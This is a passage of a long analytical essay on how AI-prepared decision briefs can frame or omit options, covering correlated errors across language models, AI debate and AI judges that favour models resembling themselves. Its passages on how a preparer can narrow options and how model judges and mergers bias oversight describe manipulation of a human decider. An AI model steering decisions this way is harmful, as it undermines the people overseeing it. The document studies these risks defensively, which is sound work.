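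The score also protects the decider against the decoy, which a clear table doesn't do. C's score is always worse than A's, by 1 + w, and removing C from the list changes neither A's score nor B's. A decider who follows her scores therefore has no reason to prefer A just because it beats C.

The job-choice experiment gives a rough idea of what happens if she skips the first step and decides on w while reading. In that experiment, the weight on the chosen job's drawbacks, relative to the weight on its advantages, fell by a little over a fifth (4.57 divided by 5.9 is about 0.77). Suppose her w starts at 0.7, which favours B. If the brief makes her lean towards A, refusals become the drawback of her favourite, and her w falls to about 0.54. That is below the threshold, so A now looks right by her own standards. The same shift works in the other direction for someone who leans towards B. Anyone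 whose w began between about 0.46 and 0.77 could therefore sincerely justify either option, depending on which one she liked first. Importance ratings on a scale from 0 to 8 are not really ratios, so these limits are only illustrative, but they show that a modest shift in weights can change the choice when two options are close.

This example also shows where the method stops helping. If she writes down a range for w that includes 0.6, the wording can still affect the choice between A and B, though she can at least see this from the range. In the disease problem, the criterion "save as many lives as possible on average" doesn't separate the programmes, because both save 200 lives on average. To choose between them she would have to commit to an attitude towards risk, and that attitude is what the two wordings change.

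### What the criteria leave out

D has the best score of the four at w = 0.5 and at w = 1, but the formula can't select an option that isn't in the brief. The formula also leaves out D's disadvantage, the three-month delay. A decider who thinks only about the model's behaviour when she writes her criteria may not mention time.

Such omissions seem to be common. In 2008 Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. The participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. If this is typical, someone who fixes her criteria in one sitting and refuses to change them will judge every option by the same incomplete list.

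Written criteria might still lead her towards D. Suppose she does think of time and writes that she would accept a delay of up to three months for a clear improvement. When she opens the brief, she will find that none of the options involves a delay, and she can ask why. The criteria then help her notice missing options as well as score the ones she is given.

The other way is to set a target. With w = 1, she might write down a target score of 8 or lower. The options in the brief score 11, 9 and 13, so she would reject all three and ask for more. D, which scores 7, would then meet the target. But she has to choose the target without knowing what is possible, so missing it is a useful reason to ask for more options but a poor reason to keep refusing them. If she had written 10, she would have accepted B and never heard of D, and if she had written 5, she would have rejected everything, including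 D.

### Who words the criteria?

Criteria need wording, just as options do. The decider could answer either of these questions:

- How many needless refusals are as bad as one deceptive answer?
- How many deceptive answers are as bad as one needless refusal?

The two questions ask for the same information, since one answer should be the inverse of the other. But suppose people like to answer in whole numbers. Anyone who answers "two" or more to the first question has a w of 0.5 or less, which favours A. Anyone who answers the second question with a whole number of at least one has a w of 1 or more, which favours B. An experiment would be needed to find out how many people round their answers like this, but Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that preferences can reverse with the way a researcher asks for them, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

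Asking both questions is an easy precaution. If she answers "two" to the first and "one" to the second, her answers imply a w of 0.5 and a w of 1, so she learns, before any option can influence her, that her view is not settled. This is the same check as reading a brief in two frames, but easier to interpret because she has no favourite to defend yet.

The problem is more serious if the preparer drafts the criteria, because the preparer knows which options they will favour. It is still tempting to let the preparer do it, since the preparer knows the subject and the decider is busy. If a draft lists deception twice, say as "truthfulness" and "user trust", and gives each the same weight as refusals, the decider will think she has agreed to equal weights, when w has actually fallen from 1 to 0.5 and A has overtaken B. A draft might also include the reasonable-sounding condition that any method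 must fit the current release schedule. The decider would then have signed a condition that rules out D before anyone had mentioned it.

The decider should therefore write her own list first, then check the preparer's for anything she forgot. The preparer can still influence her through the additions she accepts, but less than if she had started from the preparer's draft, and she can see which criteria came from each list.

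### Do the options teach people what they value?

The more principled objection to fixing criteria in advance is that people often learn what they care about by looking at real alternatives. A decider who has never thought much about needless refusals may write w = 0.2 because refusing a harmless request seems like a minor nuisance. Then she reads that A would turn away nine users in every hundred, some of whom have nobody else to ask, and decides 0.2 was too low. It would be strange to insist that she keep a number she now considers thoughtless.

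The results on job offers count against the idea that most such changes reflect learning. If students had learned from the two offers that a short commute was unimportant to them, they should still have thought so 15 minutes or a week later, but mostly they did not. Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct such preferences to serve the decision at hand. They see this as an advantage, because a person whose values shifted permanently with every choice would have less freedom in the next one. But the experiment used familiar features such as salary and holidays, and students presumably already had views about these. Someone facing an unfamiliar trade-off may have more to learn from the options.

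Part of the answer is to give her the material to learn from before she knows which option it will favour, as the attribute descriptions in Carlson and Pearo's experiment did. She could read what a needless refusal looks like in practice, and that the rates run from 4% to 10%, without being told which method produces which rate. But she would still depend on the preparer for the range. If the list included D, the range would start at 3%, so even this summary is affected by the omission.

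She can still revise her weights if she keeps the originals and records each change with her reason. She, or someone checking her work, can then calculate whether a change altered the winner. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves B ahead of A, but a further cut to 0.5 puts A ahead, and that change needs closer checking if she was leaning towards A at the time. A good reason should also hold if the options' labels are swapped. "I had not thought about users who have nobody else to ask" applies to refusals from any option, whereas "A is so strong on honesty that the refusals matter less" applies only to A.

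The evidence supports some parts of this procedure better than others. Holyoak and Simon found that people struggle to recall their earlier judgements, which is a good reason to write the original weights down. The fact that the students' preferences faded suggests a simple test in which she puts the brief away and writes w again a week later. If w has returned to its original value, the revision probably came from her liking for A. If it has not, she may have learned something, but in the job experiment about a third of the gap in importance was still there after a week, so a lasting change doesn't prove that she did.

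Less evidence supports the requirement to give reasons. When LeBoeuf and Shafir asked students to justify their choices, the framing effects did not shrink. A person whose values have shifted towards A will easily find a reason for the shift. The reason is more useful to a reviewer, who can compare it with the timing and direction of the change. A voluntary log would also miss some of the people it is meant for, because the 41% of advisers who paid to see their commission first are unlikely to keep a careful record of how it influenced them.

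## Does having several independently trained models propose the options help?

The first three remedies work mainly on options the preparer has already listed, so none of them would reliably bring D, the three-month delay, to the decider's attention. The fourth is meant to find such missing options. Several separately trained AI models each list options for the same question without seeing the others' lists, and the decider chooses from the combined set.

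This helps only if the models overlook different things. Engineers tried the same idea on software, having several people write a program from one specification and then taking a vote among the programs. They expected the vote to catch most bugs because separate authors would make separate mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on a million inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had never met made mistakes in the same parts.

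### How much a second list adds

Suppose each model omits a given good option with probability p. If the omissions are independent, two models both omit it with probability p². If the omissions correlate at r, the probability is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The extra term is the covariance between the two models' omissions. Each omission is a yes-or-no variable with variance p(1 − p), so a correlation of r gives a covariance of r·p(1 − p).

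If each model omits option D 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and their omissions are correlated (r = 0.24), both omit it 14% of the time, compared with 9% if they were independent. Adding a second model's list therefore still cuts the risk of missing D by about half. But if the first list is already known to lack D, the second also lacks it 47% of the time (0.14/0.3), compared with 30% if the models were independent.

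For larger groups, statisticians use the effective number of models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.24, five models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 4.2.

The value of r here, 0.24, comes from a study of AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports it as the average correlation between the errors of different models in one of its experiments. The figure is a placeholder, because leaving an option off a list is a different kind of failure from picking the worse of two answers.

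The effective number describes how precisely a group's average is known, whereas the decider wants to know the chance that every model omits the same option. For more than two models, r alone doesn't determine that chance. The table shows three cases, all with p = 0.3. In the first, omissions are independent. In the other two, r is 0.24, but the omissions overlap for different reasons. In "varying difficulty", some options are harder to think of than others, and all the models omit the hard ones more often (calculated with a beta distribution). In "shared blind spot", no model ever proposes about 9% of good options, and the models omit the rest independently.

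| Number of models | All omit it: independent | All omit it: varying difficulty | All omit it: shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 9.3% |

Asking a fifth or tenth model is still worthwhile if options differ only in how hard they are to find, but if the models share a blind spot, almost all of the benefit comes from the second and third models, and further models won't propose the missing options.

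The assumed p of 0.3 may be too low as well. In *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), four models saw the earlier work behind each of 77 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference and had to predict the direction the paper took. Given ten tries, the best model matched the real direction for 49% of the papers. The 51% miss rate is closer to the chance of omitting one particular option that turned out to matter than to the chance of omitting good options in general, since the model may have proposed something just as good when it missed. With p = 0.5 and the same r, two models would both omit the option 31% of the time.

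### Do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which has more answers per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

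These percentages describe the answers models give when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of r. For a list of options, they suggest that if two models overlook D, both may well offer the same substitute, and the decider could then mistake a shared omission for agreement on the best options.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their accuracy rose. They measured similarity across 130 models, using a score that is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy would predict. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and they do not claim to know its cause.

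This makes 0.24 look optimistic for the models a developer would use. Hossain and colleagues also tested three recent judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. If omissions correlated that strongly, two models would both omit an option 21% of the time, and an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than two independent ones. Some of the correlation arose because certain items were hard for all such judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for that, the average correlation between pairs of frontier judges fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The adjustment helps explain the overlap but doesn't help the decider, because an option that every model finds hard to think of is still missing from her list.

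Before asking for lists, a developer might want to know which pair of models is least likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the models' ordinary writing. They took 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress pairs of answers together. If adding one text to another barely lengthens the compressed file, the two share a good deal of structure. The measure is

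(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined. They then subtracted the part that they could predict by scrambling the order of the characters, which leaves similarity in how the texts are put together.

Across ten benchmarks, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure failed together less often. The rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on every benchmark. The most distant fifth of pairs scored about half as high for shared failure as the closest fifth (0.086 vs. 0.167). Similarity of meaning, the more obvious thing to check, showed no clear relationship with shared failure once accuracy was held fixed. The evidence covers only pairs of existing models, and Tieman and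 Markou leave open whether choosing distant models improves a group's output.

### Do models have the same ideas?

Proposing options has no right answer, unlike exams and judging tasks. The closest large study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. Software scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen series wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not give true diversity if its members share training data and methods.

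Their scores are hard to interpret, however, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original answers and found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs of answers to one request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Neither study has a usable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the hired writers had used AI.

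The researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The rest used dozens of less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. A decider who took one answer from each of five models could therefore easily get the river all five times. Asking each model for a long list should turn up more of the rare ideas than adding another model that gives one answer. Rewording the request to demand originality made the texts more varied, but it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas (about 3.3 per topic before and 4.0 after, a difference that chance could explain).

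Studies that compare models with people mostly find that people's ideas vary more. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared AI's and students' ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. Potential customers preferred the AI's ideas on average, which were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. But the AI's ideas resembled one another more than the students' ideas did. Pooling ideas from several vendors' models raised diversity, as did assigning a model different personas or constraints. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 covered more of the range that people had explored, but models still had trouble reaching some parts of it.

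The same pattern appears in research proposals, which are closer to the options in the invented brief. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the ideas in real papers with ideas that models produced from the same background reading. Models from every family tended to propose combining existing approaches, while human ideas took a wider range of forms. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that AI agents worked on the same tasks and used the same methods as human researchers but paired them differently. Even a group of the strongest models covered only about half of the human pairings. In design, *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models from several providers all tended to propose digital products when given the same brief, even when prompted to be creative.

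These results fit the last column of the earlier table best, because they suggest that all the models tend to miss the same kinds of options. They don't show that the missing ideas were good, and in product design the people's ideas were more varied but worse on average. But a decider who worries about omissions needs variety more than average quality, since she can discard a bad option but can't choose one that isn't listed. At least one list should therefore come from a person who hasn't seen the models' lists.

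### What counts as independent?

A developer who wants independent lists could use models that come from different companies or differ in base model, training data or training method. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer adjusts it for particular uses.

Changing only the random seed used in later training helps very little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with the same method but different seeds. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Asking one model the same question five times presumably helps even less, since the model is the same each time.

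A different company is a better sign of independence, but not a reliable one. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Models built on the same architecture agreed more often by 8 points. They also found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the two. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from using different companies' models among the strongest judges, where the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

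Overlapping training data may be part of the reason. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI and legal judgement, notes that many leading models probably draw on the same collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people each know different things, whereas a language model blends all of that knowledge into one distribution. Two companies that blend much the same material would end up with similar distributions. None of these studies varied the data while holding everything else fixed, so how much the data contributes is unknown.

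The evidence on training methods is also thin. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests. When Hossain and colleagues briefly trained small judge models further on preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

Mixing strong models with weaker ones looks more promising. In the work on judges, errors of the strongest models correlated at only 0.07 with errors of small, freely downloadable models on one dataset, and at 0.17 on another. A weaker model omits more, but its omissions may be different. When two models omit an option with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both omit it with probability

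p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Two strong models that each omit 30% of good options, with omissions correlated at r = 0.42, both omit a good option 18% of the time. Pairing one of them with a weak model that omits half of the good options gives 17% at r = 0.07 and 19% at r = 0.17. The weak model is about as useful as a second strong one, and it is usually much cheaper. This assumes that it can propose the option at all, which is doubtful for a highly technical training method but likely for an ordinary option such as waiting three months.

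Whichever models a developer chooses, they can all leave out the same options because they were asked the same question. If the developer asks five models for "training methods that would make the model more honest before the June release", all five have a good reason to leave out a delay, so their omissions would correlate almost perfectly, however different the models were. The developer can reduce this correlation by wording the question in more than one way, for example by telling one model that the schedule is fixed and another that it isn't. The decider should see the wording of each request, because it is the first place where someone can narrow the set of options.

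### Do deciders gain from rival proposals?

A fuller list of options helps only if the decider uses it well. Management researchers have studied a related question since the 1960s, using two techniques for people who would otherwise receive a single recommendation. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the recommended plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone uses the same data to build a counterplan on opposite assumptions, and the decider hears arguments for both plans. Dialectical inquiry more closely resembles rival option sets because it adds an option.

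In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments that compared these techniques with the "expert approach", in which the decider receives one expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than the expert approach, while dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage. This is discouraging for the remedy, since criticism seems to have helped more than an additional plan did. However, the experiments mostly used business cases and student participants, and the researchers favoured cases in which one answer was better on the facts because they needed a standard for a good decision. A counterplan can be useless in such cases because the original plan was already close to the best one. A counterplan would matter more when the original list lacks an option that the decider would have preferred, and the experiments were not designed to create that situation.

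Another experiment suggests a reason to prefer separately trained models to one model playing several parts. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced better solutions than groups with a member assigned to play devil's advocate. Likewise, a model told to propose something different may offer a token alternative that it would never have chosen by its own ranking. The experiment did not test whether people respond to AI dissent in the same way, so it is only weak evidence here.

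Researchers have tested opposing AI arguments more directly through AI debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% with no help, and they did better than judges who heard from only one AI adviser. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues ran AI debates over disputed claims about COVID-19 and again found that human judges were more accurate after hearing two opposing models than after hearing one.

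These results support the use of rival models for the factual parts of a decision. If one model estimates that D would leave deceptive answers at 4%, another can dispute the estimate, and the decider will probably judge it better after hearing both. The results are less informative about choosing between A and D once she accepts the figures. Debate is supposed to work because a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, and "a needless refusal is half as bad as a deceptive answer" is not true or false in the same way. A debate about such a judgment may be won by whichever model argues better, much as a strong political frame beats a weak one. These debates also start with the two answers already chosen, so they test how well the judge uses a set of options, not whether the set is complete.

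### What a long list costs

Three models that each propose four options could leave the decider with twelve. A 2000 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper suggests that having more options might discourage people from choosing. Shoppers at a grocery store could taste from a display of either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

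Later work found much weaker effects. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found that the number of options had almost no effect on average. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that long lists do harm mainly when the options are hard to compare and when people don't know what they want. Both conditions hold for a decider with unsettled values who has to weigh deception against refusals. Committing to criteria in advance should help, because a decider who has already fixed her weights can score twelve options almost as easily as three, and then study only the best few.

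A long list also brings more decoys. Each model might include a weak variant of its own favourite, as C was of A in the invented brief. With a dozen options, a decider is less likely to notice that several are just weaker versions of another. Scoring protects her from this too.

### Whoever merges the lists becomes a preparer

A person or model usually has to combine the lists, and takes over much of the influence that the remedy was meant to spread. The combiner decides whether "delay release by three months" and "spend an extra quarter on testing" are one option or two, picks the wording, chooses which option comes first and, if the list is to stay short, drops some.

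A second model is useful for the options that only it proposes, and keeping only the options that most models proposed would remove them. An option that many models propose also deserves less trust than the count suggests. In the work on judges, unanimous agreement among ten models carried about as much evidence as agreement among 3.5 independent ones.

Having another AI model merge the lists creates a further problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of others and found that they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from their own company. A merging model that ranks proposals and cuts the bottom half could therefore harm the decider by removing the most unusual lists first, because they came from the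 models least like it. This is an inference from results on exam questions to the ranking of options.

Mechanical rules leave less room for this. The merger could keep every option, combine two only when their descriptions and figures match, put them in random order and mark which model proposed each one. To shorten the list, it could drop any option that another beats on every measure. In the invented example, this removes the decoy, C, but also B, because D has lower rates of both deception (4% against 5%) and refusals (3% against 4%). B survives only if time is also a measure. Otherwise, this seemingly neutral rule deletes the best option for a decider who puts refusals first and can't wait three months. The measures have to come from the decider's own criteria, and the full list should stay available for her to check.

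If each model estimates the results of its own proposals, the proposals from the most optimistic models will look best. Having every model estimate every proposal is fairer. The borrowed correlation applies more directly here, because estimating how well an option will perform is a kind of judging. Five estimates that agree should therefore count as two or three independent ones at most.

If the lists are kept separate until the end, the decider can also roughly estimate how many options are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. In the same way, if two models each list 14 options and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. The two lists together contain 18 different options, so about two are missing.

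Correlated omissions make this estimate too optimistic. Suppose there are 20 good options, with p = 0.3 and r = 0.24. On average the models would share 10.8 options and together list 17.2, and the method would estimate a total of 18.1. That implies about one missing option when nearly three are missing, so the decider should treat the result as a minimum. The count also gives every option equal weight, and it doesn't show whether the missing ones include D.

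## Do these remedies still work when an AI system prepares the choice?

Most experiments on the first three remedies used short problems written by psychologists, often ones that had produced strong effects in earlier studies. A brief from a language model is usually longer, and nobody has tuned it to produce a particular bias, so its framing may be weaker, though it may also be harder to notice.

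### Do people notice an AI summary's influence?

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied the AI summaries that Amazon displays with customer reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description and rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. They gave both ratings again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers randomized which source each participant saw first.

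The researchers edited Amazon's real summaries by hand into a positive and a negative version with the same structure, so that the camera's autofocus was described as fast in one and slow in the other. The four reviews were either all positive or all negative. Participants saw every combination, so the summary and the reviews sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

On average, the summary moved opinions 0.64 points towards its verdict, but its placement made a large difference. The next table shows the movement in points for each placement, calculated from the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' model for someone with an average earlier rating.

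| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Averaged over both versions, the summary moved opinions by 0.89 points when people read it before the reviews and by 0.39 when they read it after. This difference is the finding that matters for prepared decisions, because the text was the same both times. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because a seller's description leaves most readers with a good opinion, which has more room to fall than to rise. None of this is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the positive and negative versions contain different facts and readers should respond to them.

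After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it higher. The true ratio may be larger, because they also give 28% as the share of cases in which the summary had more influence but the participant ranked the reviews higher. That share leaves out the cases in which participants correctly ranked the summary higher. Unless ties explain the difference, adding those cases brings the figure to about 38%, or two and a half times the 15.6%.

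This result calls for caution because the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance and asked about helpfulness, not influence. Someone could call a summary unhelpful while knowing that it had swayed her. People also had some idea of what had influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have more influence. As a group, the participants were sceptical of the summaries, which they ranked no higher than the seller's description. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But the main analysis did not single out the most sceptical participants, so it doesn't show that they were as easily swayed as everyone else.

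If people do underestimate the influence of AI text, any remedy that depends on the decider's suspicion will probably fall short. Suppose a brief raises her opinion of training A by 0.9 points and she thinks it raised it by 0.2. If she corrects for what she noticed, 0.7 points remain. If she thinks the brief had no effect on her, she has no reason to correct anything and will skip an optional consider-the-opposite prompt. A label warning her that an AI system wrote the brief may not help either, because it is meant to lower her trust, and these participants already had little trust in the summaries. Wang and colleagues suggest making people aware of the influence instead, for example by showing them afterwards which source had influenced them. A procedure that everyone must follow, such as writing down weights before opening the brief, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on suspicion.

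The result on placement also suggests reading some of the evidence before the brief. In the invented example, that evidence is the test conversations behind the figures, which are the equivalent of the customer reviews. If the decider first read some of A's deceptive answers and needless refusals, she would probably give the brief's wording less weight. To be fair, the sample should be random, so that the preparer doesn't choose it.

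Participants were more likely to feel that they had all the information they needed when the summary and the reviews agreed (89%) than when they conflicted (81%). Those who saw only positive reviews often asked for negative ones, so people can notice a gap when the material is plainly one-sided. They would have no such cue in a brief that describes A, B and C in balanced terms but omits D.

### Framing in a conversation

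Many people now see their options in a chat instead of a document. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested classic framing problems in a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, using frames from published experiments. Before choosing, some participants answered simple yes-or-no questions, for instance about their taste in music. Others had to compare four performers whose fees and ratings depended on one another, and remember the details. After exclusions, the framing experiments had 548 participants, about 46 in each group.

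The table gives the size of each framing effect as Cohen's h, which compares two percentages and reads much like d.

| Choice | Earlier study | After a simple conversation | After a complex conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure outcome or a gamble, described by gains or losses | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Car or public transport, with or without a mention of sustainability | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Restaurants, with the distance in miles or in minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

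Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation can strengthen the framing effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With groups of 46, their 95% intervals should be about twice as wide as published, and their p-values fit the wider intervals. A direct comparison of the two kinds of conversation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the gamble and 0.25 for the transport choice, so chance could explain both increases.

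With the same chatbot, people also showed the default effect in two of three further problems, favouring an option more when it was the existing arrangement. The complexity of the conversation made no clear difference.

If later studies confirm that mental effort strengthens framing, some remedies may add to the effect they are meant to reduce. A brief that describes each option in four ways and lists objections takes a lot of effort to read, so the decider would be more tired when she made the choice than if she had read a short one.

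### Advice that fits the reader's values

An AI system can also fit its arguments to the person reading them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people weigh an adviser's decision against its reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For participants who valued kindness above achievement, the advisers took these positions:

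- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants then chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they picked the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. This preference disappeared when participants chose an adviser for new tasks. For those tasks, 12% wanted no adviser when they would only consult it, and 38% wanted none when it would act on their behalf.

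The 40% is not far above the third that random picking would produce. "The opposite decision" here means the opposite of the one the questionnaire scores favoured. Participants never gave their own decision on the dilemmas, so some of them may have agreed with the adviser. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people wanted, not whether anyone changed their mind.

Still, the result suggests that people may welcome a case against their first choice if it appeals to something they care about, which is encouraging for consider-the-opposite prompts. But the replies also show how easily one value can support either option, which is a problem for vague criteria. An AI system that knows the decider cares about honesty could recommend A because it gives the fewest deceptive answers, or B because a model that refuses a request it could handle misleads users about its abilities. She could not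 choose between these arguments using a written rule that "honesty comes first", but she could using a written weight. If she has decided that a needless refusal is half as bad as a deceptive answer, A beats B whichever honesty argument the brief makes.

### Can a model write fair alternative frames?

When an AI-prepared brief shows each option in several frames, a model will usually write them. Equivalence frames need only arithmetic, so a simple program can turn "98% honest" into "2% deceptive". Emphasis frames require judgement about which considerations deserve space, and several experiments have found that models' judgements shift with wording.

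Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested this in *DeFrame* on eight small models that anyone can download. One set of questions describes a situation involving two people from different social groups and asks which of them fits a description. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown", and a model that names someone is probably relying on a stereotype. Bias was on average twice as large when the questions had a harmful wording as when they had a neutral or positive one.

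The effect reversed on another test, which used requests involving stereotypes. Favourable wording produced more harmful answers, apparently because it made the stereotype harder to recognise. The smallest Llama model, for example, gave harmful answers to 8.8% of favourably worded requests and 3.5% of unfavourably worded ones.

Other researchers' prompts for making models fairer lowered the average bias but often left the gap between wordings in place, and on a test of yes-or-no decisions they sometimes widened it. Lim and colleagues therefore had the model answer the question, rewrite it in the opposite frame, write a short guideline for treating both versions consistently, and revise its first answer. This method reduced the gap on the stereotype questions by 92% on average. Simply asking a model to revise its answer was less reliable. With one Llama model, that request widened the gap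 on questions about gender from 3.9 to 5.1 on the bias scale, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

So a second frame seems to help a model answer consistently, perhaps more than it helps people who see both frames on one page. But this doesn't show that a model can write fair frames for human readers. The leading example in *DeFrame* pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", which are different claims because a person can be both rational and emotional. A model that reworded a brief this loosely would add a new consideration while appearing only to restate it.

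Telling an AI system to be rational doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models. One question had two parts. In the first, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a coin toss to win another $1,000. In the second, someone who has received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss that could lose them $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and the coin toss in the second.

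Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to ten questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, but less rational answers to six questions about preferences, including the one about the coin toss. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, mostly followed the usual human pattern on five of the six preference questions. Value choices are more like the preference questions, so a model's skill with probabilities is weak evidence that it will present value choices well.

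Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4%. Adding a summary of prospect theory and telling the models to avoid the mistakes it described cut rational answers by about 29% on the three questions most closely related to the theory. The models date from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But a developer who plans to add "avoid framing effects" to a preparer's instructions should test whether it helps.

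Testing only a model's final answers can miss the effect of a frame. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a specialised model that chooses from a list and attaches probabilities instead of writing text. Judged only by its final answers to the disease problem, Jev was almost immune to framing, choosing the sure programme in all 500 responses to the gain wording and in 97% of responses to the loss wording.

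The probabilities show something else. On average, the loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave the gamble by 34 percentage points. Its stated confidence in its answers fell from about 90% to somewhere between 16% and 25%. For two options, Jev calculates confidence as

2p − 1

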